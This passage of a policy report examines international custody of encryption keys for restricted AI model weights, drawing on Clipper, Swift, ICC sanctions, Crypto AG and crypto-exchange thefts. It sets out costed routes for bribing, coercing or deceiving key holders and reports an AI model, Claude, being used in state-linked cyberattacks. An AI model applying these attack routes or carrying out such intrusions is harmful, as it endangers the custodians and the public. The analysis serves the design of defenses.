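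The agents still had to trust the machine that made the keys. FIPS 185 requires each agent to generate its component independently, but in the system that Denning and Smid describe, one workstation generated the whole unit key, using random input from both agencies, and then split it. The workstation was therefore a dealer, as in Shamir's scheme, and could have kept a copy of the key. Officers from both agencies watched it work and ran a program to erase the keys afterward.

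NIST's *Approval of Federal Information Processing Standards Publication 185, Escrowed Encryption Standard (EES)* (1994) records a related complaint from an industry group that anyone who obtained a device's unit key could decrypt everything the device had ever encrypted or ever would. NIST answered that the first chips had no technical control against this, though later designs could add one. Ending access when a warrant expired therefore depended on the police erasing the key as promised.

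### Why so few people bought it

AT&T had sold between 10,000 and 15,000 of its secure telephone units by early 1996, according to *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), a report by the National Research Council, which advises the US government. Some of those units did not contain a Clipper chip, and the model that relied on Clipper alone went mainly to government customers. NIST had estimated that the escrow system would cost $14 million to set up and $16 million a year to run. Even if every unit had contained the chip, the running cost would have been over $1,000 per telephone per year, about the price of the telephone. However, the escrow agents were also to hold the keys for a plug-in computer card, and the NSA had sought 750,000 of those.

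Opinion was hostile from the start. NIST received comments from 22 government bodies, 22 industry organizations and 276 individuals, and nearly all those from industry and individuals opposed the standard. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, had collected and forwarded 225 of these comments, so the count reflects organized opposition more than public opinion. A poll of 1,000 Americans is better evidence of what the public thought, and 80% said they opposed the chip after the pollsters told them about it (Time, 1994).

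In 1994, Blaze found that the chip's check on the access field was too weak to guarantee that escrow worked. NIST (1994) replied that the technology still met its basic design objective, and Denning and Smid considered the weakness impractical to exploit during a telephone call. Blaze thinks his paper may have hastened Clipper's end, but that a reliable check would not have saved it.

The secret encryption algorithm, Skipjack, damaged trust more. Of the 22 industry organizations, 15 objected to it, some because nobody outside the government could properly evaluate it. NIST could not publish it, because any manufacturer could then have sold equally strong encryption without the escrow feature. The government invited a few outside experts to examine Skipjack, and they found no significant risk of a hidden weakness, but buyers had to take their word for it. Keeping the algorithm secret also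 required tamper-resistant hardware, at a time when software could encrypt data almost for free.

Both escrow agents were in the executive branch. Everyone there ultimately answers to the President, as the National Research Council noted, so a corrupt order from the top could reach both agencies. The Treasury could also conduct some wiretaps, which gave it a conflict of interest. Dividing the key between two departments protected it against a thief inside one of them, but gave hardly any protection against the government as a whole. The Council considered moving the agents to the courts, but judges might then have to rule on misuse by their own branch. It thought the best argument for government agents was that voters can replace a government that abuses its power.

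Foreign customers, however, cannot vote in American elections. The Council thought foreign governments were very unlikely to buy equipment when the US government had openly said it could decrypt the communications, and it called the lack of a coherent international plan "a major failing". Companies with offices abroad would have had to persuade foreign partners to use the same equipment.

Most buyers had no reason to accept any of this, because they had alternatives. AT&T itself sold telephones with other algorithms and no escrow. PGP, a free program anyone could download, encrypted files and email. Clipper users could not even use the escrow as a backup, because only the authorities could recover a key. Officials accepted that careful criminals would avoid the chip and hoped that careless ones would use whatever was most common, but Clipper never became common.

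The Clipper chip probably failed mainly because free alternatives existed. A better check, a public algorithm and independent escrow agents would have answered several objections, but they would not have given customers a reason to pay for the chip. The government could have tried to ban the alternatives, but it said it would not.

### The attempt to make escrow international

After Clipper, the government tried to use export controls to spread key escrow. In 1995, it proposed letting companies export software with 64-bit keys instead of 40-bit ones if they deposited the keys with agents certified by the United States or by a foreign government that had a formal agreement with it. Late in 1996, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls*, the administration eased export controls on commercial products with "key recovery", a new name for much the same idea.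 President Clinton also appointed David Aaron, his ambassador to the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), as a special envoy to win over other governments.

Some European governments were already interested in trusted third parties, which would provide encryption services and hold or be able to reconstruct their customers' keys. A 1996 French law allowed strong encryption if users deposited their keys with an approved body. Britain consulted in 1997 on licensing such bodies. *It Came From Planet Clipper*, a law article from the period, describes foreign initiatives that the US government at least welcomed and may have orchestrated.

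The United States hoped that the OECD would endorse key recovery, but the cryptography guidelines that OECD members adopted in March 1997 were more cautious. Under the guidelines, national policies may allow lawful access to keys or decrypted data but must respect the other principles as far as possible, including privacy and the user's freedom to choose an encryption method. Governments on either side could claim support from this wording, and the guidelines were not binding. The OECD secretariat also warned readers not to use its background report to interpret the guidelines.

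The effort then lost ground quickly. In December 1998, the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, which coordinates export controls, agreed on new encryption rules without the special treatment for key recovery that the United States had sought. The Electronic Privacy Information Center's *Cryptography and Liberty 1999* (1999), an international survey by a group that campaigned against escrow, found little support for it among governments. France gave up mandatory key deposits in 1999. Britain dropped them too and passed a law in 2000 that let the authorities demand a key from whoever had it. The United States relaxed its own export rules in 2000, which removed its main means of persuasion.

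### Whose warrant opens whose key

No government had settled how key escrow would work for calls that crossed a border. Suppose a French engineer uses an American telephone to call a client in Ohio, and an American escrow agent holds the key. If the French police have a French warrant, the agent might obey it, insist on an American court order, or refuse. If the American police want to listen, the agent must know whether it may release a French citizen's key without telling France.

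In 1995, the FBI said that escrow agents for domestic products should be located in the United States and should not be foreign companies or governments. Other countries could reasonably make the same demand, which made agreement difficult. Each country would then control the keys to its own products and have to ask other countries for the keys to theirs.

Researchers connected with Royal Holloway, University of London, proposed a way around this in 1995. Every user would have a third party in their own country, and the third parties at the two ends of a conversation would share a secret from which either could work out the key. French and American police could then each go to the third party in their own country. If each of the 29 countries that belonged to the OECD in 1997 had one third party, they would need 406 such secrets, one for each pair.

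That arrangement lets each police force act without the other's permission, so a conversation is only as private as the country with the weaker privacy laws allows. A government that wanted to protect its citizens from foreign warrants would have to trust the courts of every country those citizens called. The OECD guidelines encouraged governments to cooperate but did not specify which rule to adopt.

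### Two reports and the governments' replies

In May 1997, Abelson, Anderson, Bellovin, Blaze and seven other cryptographers and computer scientists published *The Risks of Key Recovery, Key Escrow, and Trusted Third-Party Encryption*. The paper argued that businesses and police wanted different things from a spare key. A company may want to recover its own files if an employee loses a key, and it can do this at its own pace with an agent it has chosen. The police wanted access to live communications as well as files, within two hours at any time of day and without the user's knowledge. They also wanted nearly everyone to use the system.

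The authors traced most of the risks to those additional demands. Such a system might have to serve millions of users, thousands of agents and tens of thousands of law enforcement agencies around the world. An agent would have two hours to decide whether a request from an unfamiliar police force in another country was genuine. Every agent would be a new place for a dishonest employee to steal keys or for an outsider to break in. The authors said that nobody knew how to build and run a secure system on this scale, and that even a working one would be very expensive. They did not claim that escrow was mathematically impossible.

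Many of the same people published *Keys Under Doormats* in July 2015, after the FBI and the British government had called for access to encrypted phones and messages. By then, well-designed messaging systems constantly created new keys and deleted the old ones, so a thief who stole today's key could not read last year's messages. *Keys Under Doormats* argued that keeping keys for the police would undo that protection, and that access features would also make software more complicated and give attackers a concentrated target.

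One of their examples came from Greece, where unknown intruders in 2004 and 2005 used the wiretapping functions built into Vodafone's telephone exchanges to listen to about 100 people, including the prime minister. In the report, they also asked whether a British company would have to give the Chinese police access to a messaging app because people in China used it.

Governments have offered three different replies. James Comey, then FBI director, told the Senate in 2015 that he was not ready to accept that the problem was impossible to solve, and that technology companies had not tried hard enough. His reply leaves the design to the companies and does not answer the question about China.

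Ian Levy and Crispin Robinson, of the British intelligence agency GCHQ, made a more specific proposal in 2018. They suggested that a messaging company could silently add the authorities to a suspect's conversation, so that no store of keys would be needed. By looking for an alternative to escrow, they conceded much of the case against it. Critics of the proposal answered that users could no longer rely on the app to tell them who was in a conversation.

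In 2019, William Barr, then the US Attorney General, argued that the benefit to public safety could justify making consumer products slightly less secure, and pointed out that the debate was not about protecting nuclear launch codes. His argument is reasonable for ordinary phones if the added risk really is slight. But a restricted model's key might need security closer to that of launch codes, so his defense of escrow for phones does little to support custody of model keys.

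The need for escrow is also disputed. Blaze noted that investigators encountered encryption in only six of 3,194 legal wiretaps in 2010, and that it never prevented them from recovering the evidence. They could often find the information on a computer at one end of the conversation. But companies have since begun encrypting phones and messages by default, so those figures don't show how much evidence police lose today.

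### Britain and Apple's encrypted backups

In January 2025, according to press reports, the British government secretly ordered Apple to give it access to encrypted iCloud data, including the data of users outside Britain. Apple normally keeps keys to its customers' iCloud backups and can decrypt them in response to a lawful order. Customers who turn on Advanced Data Protection, an optional feature, keep the keys on their own devices, so Apple cannot read their backups. To comply for those customers, Apple would have had to redesign the feature to give itself a way to recover the keys.

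Apple instead stopped offering the feature to new users in Britain in February 2025 and challenged the order before the tribunal that hears complaints about surveillance. The government wanted the case kept secret, but the tribunal ruled in April that the public could know its basic details. American officials objected to a foreign order that could reach Americans' data. In August, Tulsi Gabbard, the US Director of National Intelligence, said that Britain had agreed to withdraw its demand. Press reports in October described a second order, limited to British users, and the dispute continued into 2026.

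So the old question about warrants was still open nearly thirty years after the OECD guidelines, even between two close allies. An owner can also refuse without defeating any encryption, as Apple did when it removed the product and left its British customers with backups that Apple could decrypt. A state under a custody agreement could similarly withdraw a restricted model from service, leaving the custodian with a key that nobody asks to use.

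### Which lessons apply to model keys

Many of the warnings from 1997 concern scale, and these apply least to keys for AI models. An international agreement might cover a few dozen models belonging to a handful of states and large companies. The custodian could know every owner personally and check each request carefully. It could also spend far more on each key. Clipper's estimated running cost of $16 million a year, divided among 20 models, would provide $800,000 a year to protect each key.

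Custody also needs less secrecy. A wiretap fails if the suspect knows about it, so Clipper's agents had to release keys without telling their users. Under a custody agreement, state A would ordinarily ask for the key to its own model, and the custodian can tell all the other parties about the request and show them the log afterward. Even if the agreement lets inspectors open a sealed deposit after a breach, they have no obvious reason to hide this from A. This openness would make it harder for a custodian's staff to misuse the official procedure, though it would not reveal a secret copy.

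The weakness that Blaze found is relevant to model custody because Clipper relied on a chip in the user's hands to enforce a rule that the user might want to break. A's data center would be in the same position, since the hardware that enforces the custodian's conditions would be in A's building. A flaw would also be more serious, because A could use it to keep a readable copy of the model indefinitely, whereas someone who got around Clipper could keep a conversation private from the police. NIST quoted estimates that a specialized laboratory would need one to four years and $1 million to $4 million to break a Clipper chip. A major state could spend hundreds of times as much to recover a valuable model.

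Free alternatives could also undermine key custody. A treaty can forbid A to run an unencrypted copy, whereas the US government never banned other kinds of encryption. But holding the key does not enforce that ban. If A had kept a spare copy, or could download an open model of similar ability, the custodian could follow its rules perfectly without affecting what A does.

Custody does not need a secret algorithm. NIST had to keep Skipjack secret to stop manufacturers from using it without escrow, but the security of encrypted weights depends on who has the key. The parties can therefore choose a published algorithm that all their experts have studied, though they would have more trouble agreeing on the hardware.

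Concentrating the keys is still a danger. The National Research Council described a small number of escrow agents as a "big, fat target", though it noted that a well-funded agent might protect keys better than their owners could. A custodian with only a few model keys to guard could be well funded, but each key would be worth much more to a thief than the key to one telephone.

A thief who stole the keys would also need the encrypted weights, which might be in a guarded data center, whereas an eavesdropper could record a Clipper call by tapping a telephone line. The parties would lose part of this advantage if they left backup copies of the encrypted weights unguarded.

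Foreign distrust may be the hardest problem to solve. Splitting the key among several governments would correct Clipper's mistake of choosing two escrow agents who both answered to the President. But foreign buyers also distrusted Clipper because the NSA had designed the chip. If a custody agreement relied on attestation by American chips, China would have to trust American companies to report truthfully which machines were running its models. NVIDIA cited Clipper in 2025 as a warning against building off-switches into chips. Aarne and Petrie's suggestion of two security processors, one from each bloc, addresses this distrust more directly than adding key holders would.

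Warrants would be a problem here too. Even if the treaty stated exactly who may ask for A's key and who must approve the request, a judge in the host state might still order the custodian to hand over its module as evidence in a criminal case. The custodian's staff would then have to choose between following the treaty and complying with the local police.

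## Coercion, bribery and insider betrayal of custodians

An outsider could turn a custodian against the agreement in four ways. Through legal compulsion, such as a court order in the host state, a government can make a custodian give up its key share or stop using it. Threats and sanctions put pressure on people, for instance by endangering their families, freezing their money or cutting off services they depend on. Bribery and recruitment get someone inside the custodian to cooperate in secret. The fourth way is to bypass the custodians' staff and go through a supplier whose equipment or software all the custodians use.

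An attacker may want to unlock the model or keep it locked. Under a six-of-nine rule, unlocking it takes six key holders and blocking it takes four, but these thresholds make an attack harder only if the attacker has to compromise each holder separately.

| Route | What the attacker must repeat for each holder | Does a six-of-nine threshold resist it? |
|---|---|---|
| Legal compulsion | A valid order in that holder's country | Yes, unless one state, or a few cooperating states, can give orders to six holders |
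| Threats and sanctions | Very little, because one state can sanction people in many countries | Partly for unlocking the model, poorly for blocking it |
| Bribery and recruitment | A separate approach to each person | Yes, mainly because every approach risks exposure |
| Compromise of a shared supplier | Nothing | No |

### Swift and the American subpoenas

Swift, a cooperative based in Belgium, carries payment instructions between banks. It used to store every message for 124 days at both of its centers, one in Europe and one in the United States. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the US Treasury sent the American center a series of administrative subpoenas, orders from an official rather than a judge. The Article 29 Working Party's *Opinion 10/2006 on the processing of personal data* (2006), by the European Union's data protection regulators, records that Swift had complied with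 64 of them. The subpoenas covered broad categories of messages, including some sent between banks within the EU.

The public learned of this from the press in June 2006. The central banks that oversee Swift had known since 2002, but they considered the matter outside their role. Many also believed their confidentiality agreements prevented them from telling the data protection authorities.

Swift had negotiated limits on how the Treasury could use the data, and the European Commission confirmed in 2009 that the Treasury had kept to them. The Belgian regulator first found that Swift had broken Belgian privacy law while caught between two legal systems, according to *SWIFT found in breach of Belgian laws* (2006) by the European digital rights group EDRi. After a longer review, the regulator decided that Swift had been obliged to obey the subpoenas and had complied with Belgian law, as Swift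 (2008) announced.

The Article 29 Working Party thought that Swift could have foreseen the subpoenas, because it had chosen to keep a full copy of its data in the United States. A custodian that stored a complete spare key abroad would take the same risk. If it stored only one share of a split key there, a subpoena would yield nothing usable. A threshold scheme therefore protects well against legal compulsion, as long as nobody keeps a backup of the whole key.

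Moving the data protected Swift's customers less than they might have hoped. Early in 2010, Swift stopped sending messages within Europe to the American center. But on August 1 an agreement between the EU and the United States took effect, and Swift now has to answer lawful requests for data at its European center too. Swift's *Terrorist Finance Tracking Program* notes that the agreement excludes payments in the EU's standard system for euro transfers. The EU agreed to this, so it was not coercion. States that hold key shares could similarly agree to honor one another's warrants. If six of the nine did so, any one of them could use a warrant to open state A's model without any holder breaking its own law.

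### Sanctions on the International Criminal Court

The International Criminal Court in The Hague tries people accused of war crimes, genocide and other grave crimes. It has 125 member states, which do not include the United States. On February 6, 2025, President Trump signed an order authorizing sanctions over the court's attempts to prosecute Americans or citizens of certain allies, including Israel. The US government immediately sanctioned the court's prosecutor, Karim Khan, and added judges and deputy prosecutors over the following months. OFAC's *International Criminal Court-related Designations* (2026), a notice from the US Treasury office that administers sanctions, lists the court's president, Tomoko Akane, on August 18, 2026.

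On October 9, 2026, the United States sanctioned the International Criminal Court itself. Secretary of State Marco Rubio said this would end up "crippling its ability to operate", as quoted in Outlook India's *US Imposes Sanctions On ICC* (2026). The National Law Review's *U.S. Sanctions the International Criminal Court Itself* explains that a temporary license still allows routine dealings, such as paying salaries and rent, until April 7, 2027. Another license, for telecommunications, business software and data storage, has no end date.

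The earlier sanctions on individuals had effects outside the United States. Kimberly Prost, a Canadian judge, lost her Dutch and Canadian credit cards, and Nicolas Guillou, a French judge, cannot use any Visa or Mastercard, according to Cybernews' *US sanctions on the ICC strengthen the case for European tech sovereignty* (2026). Khan reported losing his Microsoft email account, though Microsoft disputed this. The sanctions also bar officials' families from entering the United States, Newsday reported.

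Foreign companies comply with US sanctions because they could otherwise lose access to the American banking system, as Human Rights Watch's *US Sanctions on ICC Put Global Justice at Risk* (2026) points out. Some companies leave before they have to. CNews' *Америка бьет по Европе* (2026), a Russian technology press article published on September 21, reports that the Dutch company ProcoliX, which supplied cloud services and secure email, gave up its contracts with the court. The United States sanctioned the court as an institution more than two weeks after the article appeared.

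Custodians of model keys could face the same treatment. Choosing holders in nine countries makes it hard to get valid court orders against six of them, but it does little to stop a government from sanctioning all nine in one announcement. That government would still need six of them to give in before it could unlock the model. Officials can at least refuse publicly when the pressure is public. Nazhat Shameem Khan, one of the court's sanctioned deputy prosecutors, said that its investigations and prosecutions would continue.

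Blocking the model is easier because no holder has to give in. The model is blocked if four holders cannot pay for their buildings or get their modules repaired. A custodian that lost its technical suppliers might also be unable to approve new firmware, in which case A's machines would fail attestation after their next update.

A government can also put pressure on the International Criminal Court's member states, which met at the end of November 2026 to discuss how to delay or soften the US sanctions. Van den Berg (2026), in *International Criminal Court meets under cloud of US sanctions*, reported that they were unlikely to agree on reforms, but several diplomats said privately that the court's power to prosecute sitting leaders of non-member states could be "clarified". Parties to a custody agreement might likewise keep all nine holders but rewrite the conditions for release, and a threshold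 cannot prevent that.

The court prepared for the sanctions by paying salaries several months in advance and replacing Microsoft's office software with openDesk, a German product. A custodian could do the same, stock spare modules and keep cash in several currencies. Legal immunity might protect its staff from arrest in the host state, but it would not get a bank to reopen their accounts.

### Bribery at Coinbase

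Coinbase, an American cryptocurrency exchange, employed customer support agents overseas who could look up clients' records. On May 15, 2025, it revealed that criminals had paid some of them to copy the records. Coinbase (2025) described a "small group of insiders" and said that the theft affected less than 1% of its monthly users. That was still tens of thousands of people, and the company expected the theft to cost it up to $400 million (Weiss and Roberts, 2025). The thieves got names, addresses and images of identity documents, which they planned to use to trick customers into sending them money. They demanded $20 million to keep quiet. Coinbase refused and offered the same amount as a reward for information about them.

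In the months before it received a ransom demand on May 11, Coinbase had found several of the agents collecting information they did not need and dismissed them. It determined that they were all part of one campaign only after the demand arrived, according to Insurance Journal's *Coinbase Says Bribed Workers Leaked Data to Hacker Seeking $20 Million* (2025).

Nine governments would probably be slower to notice such a pattern. Each might quietly dismiss its own corrupt official, partly out of embarrassment, without learning that others had done the same. An agreement could require holders to tell one another about every suspicious approach, including those their officials turned down.

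### The price of six officials

The agents at Coinbase had fairly ordinary jobs, whereas a key holder could pay its officials well and watch them closely. A simple model with invented figures roughly illustrates how much this would help.

Suppose one official at each of the nine holders can make its module respond. An official who takes a bribe has a probability p of getting caught and suffering a loss L, which includes salary, pension and perhaps years in prison. The bribe must be worth at least p × L, so an attacker who needs k officials pays about k × p × L. If L is $10 million and p is one-half, each official costs $5 million and six cost $30 million. Requiring all nine would raise the total to $45 million.

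But a restricted model might be worth $1 billion to a state that lacks one. It could offer each of six officials about $167 million before the bribes cost more than the model was worth. No government pays salaries that could compete with this. Good pay may protect against the kind of offer that worked at Coinbase, but good pay alone would not deter a state.

A threshold helps more by increasing the chance that somebody reports a bribery attempt. Suppose each official has an independent 30% chance of reporting an offer and otherwise accepts it. An attacker who needs one official succeeds 70% of the time, but one who needs six succeeds only about 12% of the time. The attempt still looks worthwhile, because a 12% chance of gaining $1 billion is worth about $118 million, while an attacker who pays the officials one by one and stops at the first report will spend about $10 million on average.

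Each holder could also require two officials to act together. The US National Security Agency adopted such a rule for high-risk tasks after Edward Snowden, a contractor, leaked its documents, according to AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025). Under this rule, the attacker would have to bribe 12 people, and the chance that none of them reported it would fall to 1.4%. The attacker's expected gain would be about $14 million, only slightly more than the expected spending of $11.5 million, so any serious penalty for a state caught trying would make the attempt a loss on average.

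These results depend on officials deciding independently and on the attacker choosing them roughly at random. An intelligence service would look for people with debts, grievances or divided loyalties, and could spend years doing so. If careful selection reduced the chance that each official reported the approach to 10%, an attacker who needed 12 people would succeed 28% of the time. Officials whose own government wanted the model unlocked would not need a bribe.

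Blocking would be much cheaper. An official could claim to be ill on the day of a decision, so the probability of getting caught might be only 5%. The bribe would then be $500,000, and bribing one official at each of four holders would cost $2 million. Requiring two officials at each holder would not raise this price, because the absence of either one is enough to block the holder's participation.

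### Crypto AG and its customers

A supplier can give an attacker access to every key holder without their knowledge, so the attacker doesn't need to bribe or threaten any of them. Crypto AG, a company in the Swiss town of Zug, sold cipher machines to governments for decades. The CIA and the BND, West Germany's foreign intelligence service, secretly bought the company in 1970, and it then sold machines whose messages the two agencies could read. The BND later sold its share, but the CIA remained an owner until 2018. Journalists exposed the operation in February 2020.

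More than 100 countries bought the company's devices, according to Swissinfo. Many were rivals and would have passed a test of political independence, but they shared a supplier. If nine of them had kept key shares in modules that the company had weakened, the two agencies might have obtained all nine shares, enough to reconstruct the key whatever the threshold. Press reports said Iran and Algeria used the machines during the hostage negotiations that led to the Algiers Accords. If so, the United States could read the messages of Algeria, the neutral intermediary.

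Crypto AG's Swiss address had reassured its customers. In November 2020, a Swiss parliamentary inquiry found that the country's intelligence service had known since 1993 that foreign agencies were behind the company, SecurityWeek reported. The government did not learn this until late 2019. According to *The report of a Swiss investigation into the case of Crypto AG* (2020), which translates part of the findings, the Swiss service used what it knew to decrypt foreign communications and did not tell the responsible minister. A host government can therefore intend to be neutral while one of its agencies works with another state.

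### When several approvals fail together

Ronin, a network built for the online game Axie Infinity, required five of nine validators to approve each withdrawal. On March 23, 2022, thieves obtained five approvals and took cryptocurrency worth about $600 million. They needed to break into only one company, the game's developer, Sky Mavis, which ran four of those five validators. A separate organization ran the fifth, but it had let Sky Mavis sign on its behalf during a busy period in late 2021, and nobody revoked the permission when the arrangement ended. Sky Mavis discovered the theft six days later, after a user could not withdraw money.

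Bybit, another cryptocurrency exchange, lost about $1.5 billion on February 21, 2025. Several people had to approve transfers from the account. They approved what looked on their screens like a routine transfer, but the instruction they signed gave the thieves control of the account. The thieves had compromised the outside supplier of the software that all the signers used. The FBI attributed both thefts to North Korean hackers.

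At Bybit, the signers were honest but deceived, so nobody needed to bribe or threaten them. The holders of a model key could be deceived in a similar way. Suppose six governments agree to let A run a program for vaccine research, and all six use the same software to check the program's fingerprint. An attacker who controls that software could show them the right fingerprint while they approve a different program. To prevent this, each government would need to calculate the fingerprint on its own equipment, using software from a different source.

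AI is also reducing the skilled labor needed to attack several holders at once. The strongest state hacking organizations have more than 1,000 staff, according to AI Frontiers, and few attackers can afford that. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it believed was working for the Chinese state had used Claude against about 30 organizations. Claude did most of the work, although only a few of the attacks succeeded. Models released in 2026 are much better at such tasks.

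A threshold makes the overall risk very sensitive to each holder's risk. If better tools doubled each holder's independent risk of a break-in from 10% to 20%, the chance that an attacker captures six of the nine would rise almost 50-fold, to 0.3%. Custodians can use the same models to find and repair flaws in their own systems, but they would have to keep up with attackers at all nine sites.

### Defenses and what they cost

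Placing holders under different legal systems is the most direct protection against compulsion. Separate locations are not enough, because a government can also give orders to the company that maintains a module or to its own citizens on the staff. A module in Brazil with an American maintenance contractor is partly under American law. Negotiators would have to check each holder's ownership, contracts and staff nationalities, and repeat the check whenever a supplier changed owners. They would also need nine agreements with host states, and urgent repairs would have to comply with nine sets of security rules.

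Varied hardware helps most against the kind of attack that succeeded with Crypto AG. Aarne and Petrie suggest several ways for rivals to supervise the manufacture of security processors. Each bloc could keep a representative at the factory, and someone other than the manufacturer would test every processor. In their example, duplicate parts might raise security costs from 5% to 10% of the price of an AI chip. That increase would be significant across a million chips, but it would add very little to the total cost of nine custody modules.

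The parties would need so few modules that they could also afford to destroy most of those they bought. Suppose they order 90, choose nine at random to use and take the other 81 apart. To expect six altered modules among the nine in use, a dishonest manufacturer would have to alter 60 of the 90, and inspectors would probably open about 54 of those. But inspectors could catch only modules that differ from the approved design, not weaknesses in the design itself. So the parties would also want several independent designs, each with its own reviewers and repairs.

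Rotating staff gives recruiters less time to cultivate an official, and a successor may discover misconduct. But rotation also increases the number of people who have had access. Nine holders with two officials each need 18 people at a time, but if everyone changes every two years, 90 people will have done the job within a decade. New staff also make more mistakes, as happened with drand when a new employee overwrote a key.

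Duress procedures let an official under threat warn the other key holders. The official might enter a special code that seems to approve the request but tells the other holders to stop. The module should not produce a false partial decryption, since the attacker could check it and discover the trick. An attacker who knows about the code may threaten to punish the official if the release fails, so some officials will not dare to use it. Frequent false alarms would also tempt the other holders to ignore the code. A duress code is little use against a court order, because officials who used it could be defying their own country's law.

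Public logs are more useful against secret orders. The subpoenas to Swift stayed secret for more than four years, partly because its overseers felt obliged to keep quiet. If the agreement required a custodian to publish every request before acting on it, a secret order would force the custodian to violate either the order or the agreement. Other parties could at least watch for missing or late entries. But publishing requests could reveal to A's enemies that A was in trouble, and a log that named the officials who voted would give a hostile government a list of people to sanction. The log could record each country's vote without names, but the public would then find it harder to hold individuals responsible.

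A delay before release gives honest holders time to act on a warning. Suppose every module waits three days after the sixth approval, and any three holders can cancel the request in that time. If an attacker has bribed or threatened six officials, the other three can still stop the release, provided that the modules are sound and the six cannot switch off the delay. The delay also helps only if somebody reads the notices. The Ronin theft went unnoticed for six days, so a three-day wait would have made no difference without better monitoring. The rule also makes the model easier to block, because three holders can do it instead of four.

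During a three-day wait, an outbreak that doubles every week grows by about a third, and a cyberattack may be over before the model starts. For emergencies, the parties could shorten the wait to an hour for programs they had reviewed in advance, such as one that only searches A's own networks for weaknesses. Attackers would then try to get their requests approved as emergencies, so the holders would have to review emergency programs especially strictly and limit how long each could run.

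## Why leading AI states might refuse

No state has to deposit its keys, so even a secure custodian could end up with no keys worth protecting. Refusals by the United States and China alone might be enough to cause this. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the United States controls about 75% of the world's AI computing power and China another 15%.

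### What the leader would be risking

Suppose a state has the world's most capable AI model. Its armed forces use the model to defend their networks, and many of its companies depend on it. The government might treat the model much as it treats its most important weapons. In June 2026, CIA Director John Ratcliffe compared the most advanced models' capabilities to nuclear weapons (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). No nuclear power has given other states a veto over its whole arsenal. The nearest precedent is much narrower. Between 1959 and 1963, Britain and the United States each held a key to the Thor missiles based in England.

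Supporters of custody can point out that an agreement would cover only a few models, but these would be the most capable ones. They can also argue that a state would get a lock on its rival's models in return, but that lock is useful only if the rival has no other copies.

A would worry most about a war or a major cyberattack, when some key holders might be neutral, frightened or allied with the enemy. Stored licenses and programs approved in advance would help A through the first days, but they would not last through a long war.

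Custody could also expose A's secrets. A custodian that has only the key cannot read the weights, but its records show when A starts the model and on how many machines, which could warn B of a military operation even if the hardware were secure. A would have to trust the hardware too. Aarne and Petrie suggest starting from open-source security projects such as OpenTitan and Caliptra, whose designs anyone can inspect. They also consider having each bloc build the sealed enclosures for the other's chips, since each would then want to build an enclosure that its rival could not open. They would not have the blocs build each other's security processors, because the maker could hide a flaw that let it restrict the other bloc's chips.

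The leader would also give up more than its followers. If state A's model is two years ahead of state B's and the keys to both go into custody, A loses the use of a better model. A might still accept if it expected B to catch up, because it would be trading a temporary lead for a lasting limit on B. It would not have this reason to accept if it expected its lead to grow, for instance because its models were speeding up its own AI research. A would then prefer to wait, while B became more anxious for an agreement.

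Finally, B might keep a hidden copy. The need for chips would limit how much work B could do with it. If one running copy needs eight GPUs, a secret site with 800 can run 100 copies, while an open deployment on 100,000 GPUs can run 12,500. B would have less than 1% of A's former capacity, and Aarne and Petrie expect national intelligence agencies to search for such sites. But 100 copies may be enough to find weaknesses in A's power grid or design a pathogen.

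The possibility of hidden copies makes the other objections more serious. A slow decision by the custodian would leave both states without their best models if both models were locked, but it might leave only state A without one if state B had secretly kept a copy. If A can't rule this out, it could obviously protect itself by hiding a copy too. If both states did so, the custodian would no longer control either state's access to its model.

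### The Baruch Plan

The United States faced a similar choice in 1946, when it was the only country with atomic bombs. On June 14, the US representative, Bernard Baruch, presented a plan to the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission. Under the plan, an international authority would own or manage every atomic activity that could threaten world security, from uranium mines to the plants that made bomb material. It would license and inspect other atomic activities. States that broke the rules would be punished, and no member of the Security Council could veto their punishment.

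Much of the plan came from a report by a group under Dean Acheson, a senior State Department official, and David Lilienthal, who ran a large public power company. The group proposed spreading the authority's plants around the world so that if a country seized those on its own territory, other countries would have comparable ones. Forethought places data centers in several founding states partly for a similar reason.

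Baruch said the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stock only once the system of control was working effectively, but he gave no date. In July, Truman wrote to him that the country should not throw away its gun until it was sure the rest of the world could not arm against it.

Five days after Baruch's speech, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. A treaty would first ban atomic weapons, the parties would destroy their stocks within three months after it took effect, and the Security Council veto would remain. Under the American plan, the Soviet Union would have opened its mines and factories to foreigners while the United States still had its bombs. The Soviet government also expected America's allies to dominate the authority and objected to outsiders managing part of its economy. Stalin had already ordered a crash program to build a bomb,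 and historians disagree about whether he would have accepted any plan. The commission approved the American proposals on December 30 by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but they never took effect, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949.

Leading states do not always reject international control. In 1946 the United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, proposed international control of atomic energy in the Baruch Plan, and the Soviet Union refused. But the plan let the United States keep its bombs until controls on other countries were in place. A similar offer today would let the United States keep a usable copy of its best model until inspectors had confirmed that China's models were all locked. China would have good reason to refuse, and the United States would presumably refuse an offer that required it to lock its own models first.

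Encryption could avoid part of this problem. Two states could deposit their keys in the same hour, whereas nobody could have placed the Soviet Union's mines and America's bombs under international control at the same time. But each state would still have to let the other search its data centers for spare copies, and the state that did so first would reveal more. The leading state would also keep its engineers' knowledge, as the United States would have done after destroying its bombs.

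### What Washington and Beijing have said

At a UN Security Council debate on AI on September 24, 2025, Michael Kratsios, the White House's chief science and technology adviser, said the United States totally rejected efforts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI" (Arms Control Association, *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*). According to Digital Watch's *UNGA 80, US rejects a centralised AI rulebook*, the United States argues that countries should keep control of their own AI policies and that the UN is the wrong place to manage the technology. Axios (2025) noted that the United States might therefore stay outside any global agreement on dealing with AI disasters.

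Kratsios also called concern about existential risk from AI an "ideological fixation", according to CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*. He wanted partner countries to build their AI on American infrastructure. At a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, he again rejected global AI governance, saying bureaucracy and centralized control would hold AI back (SpaceDaily, *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance*, 2026).

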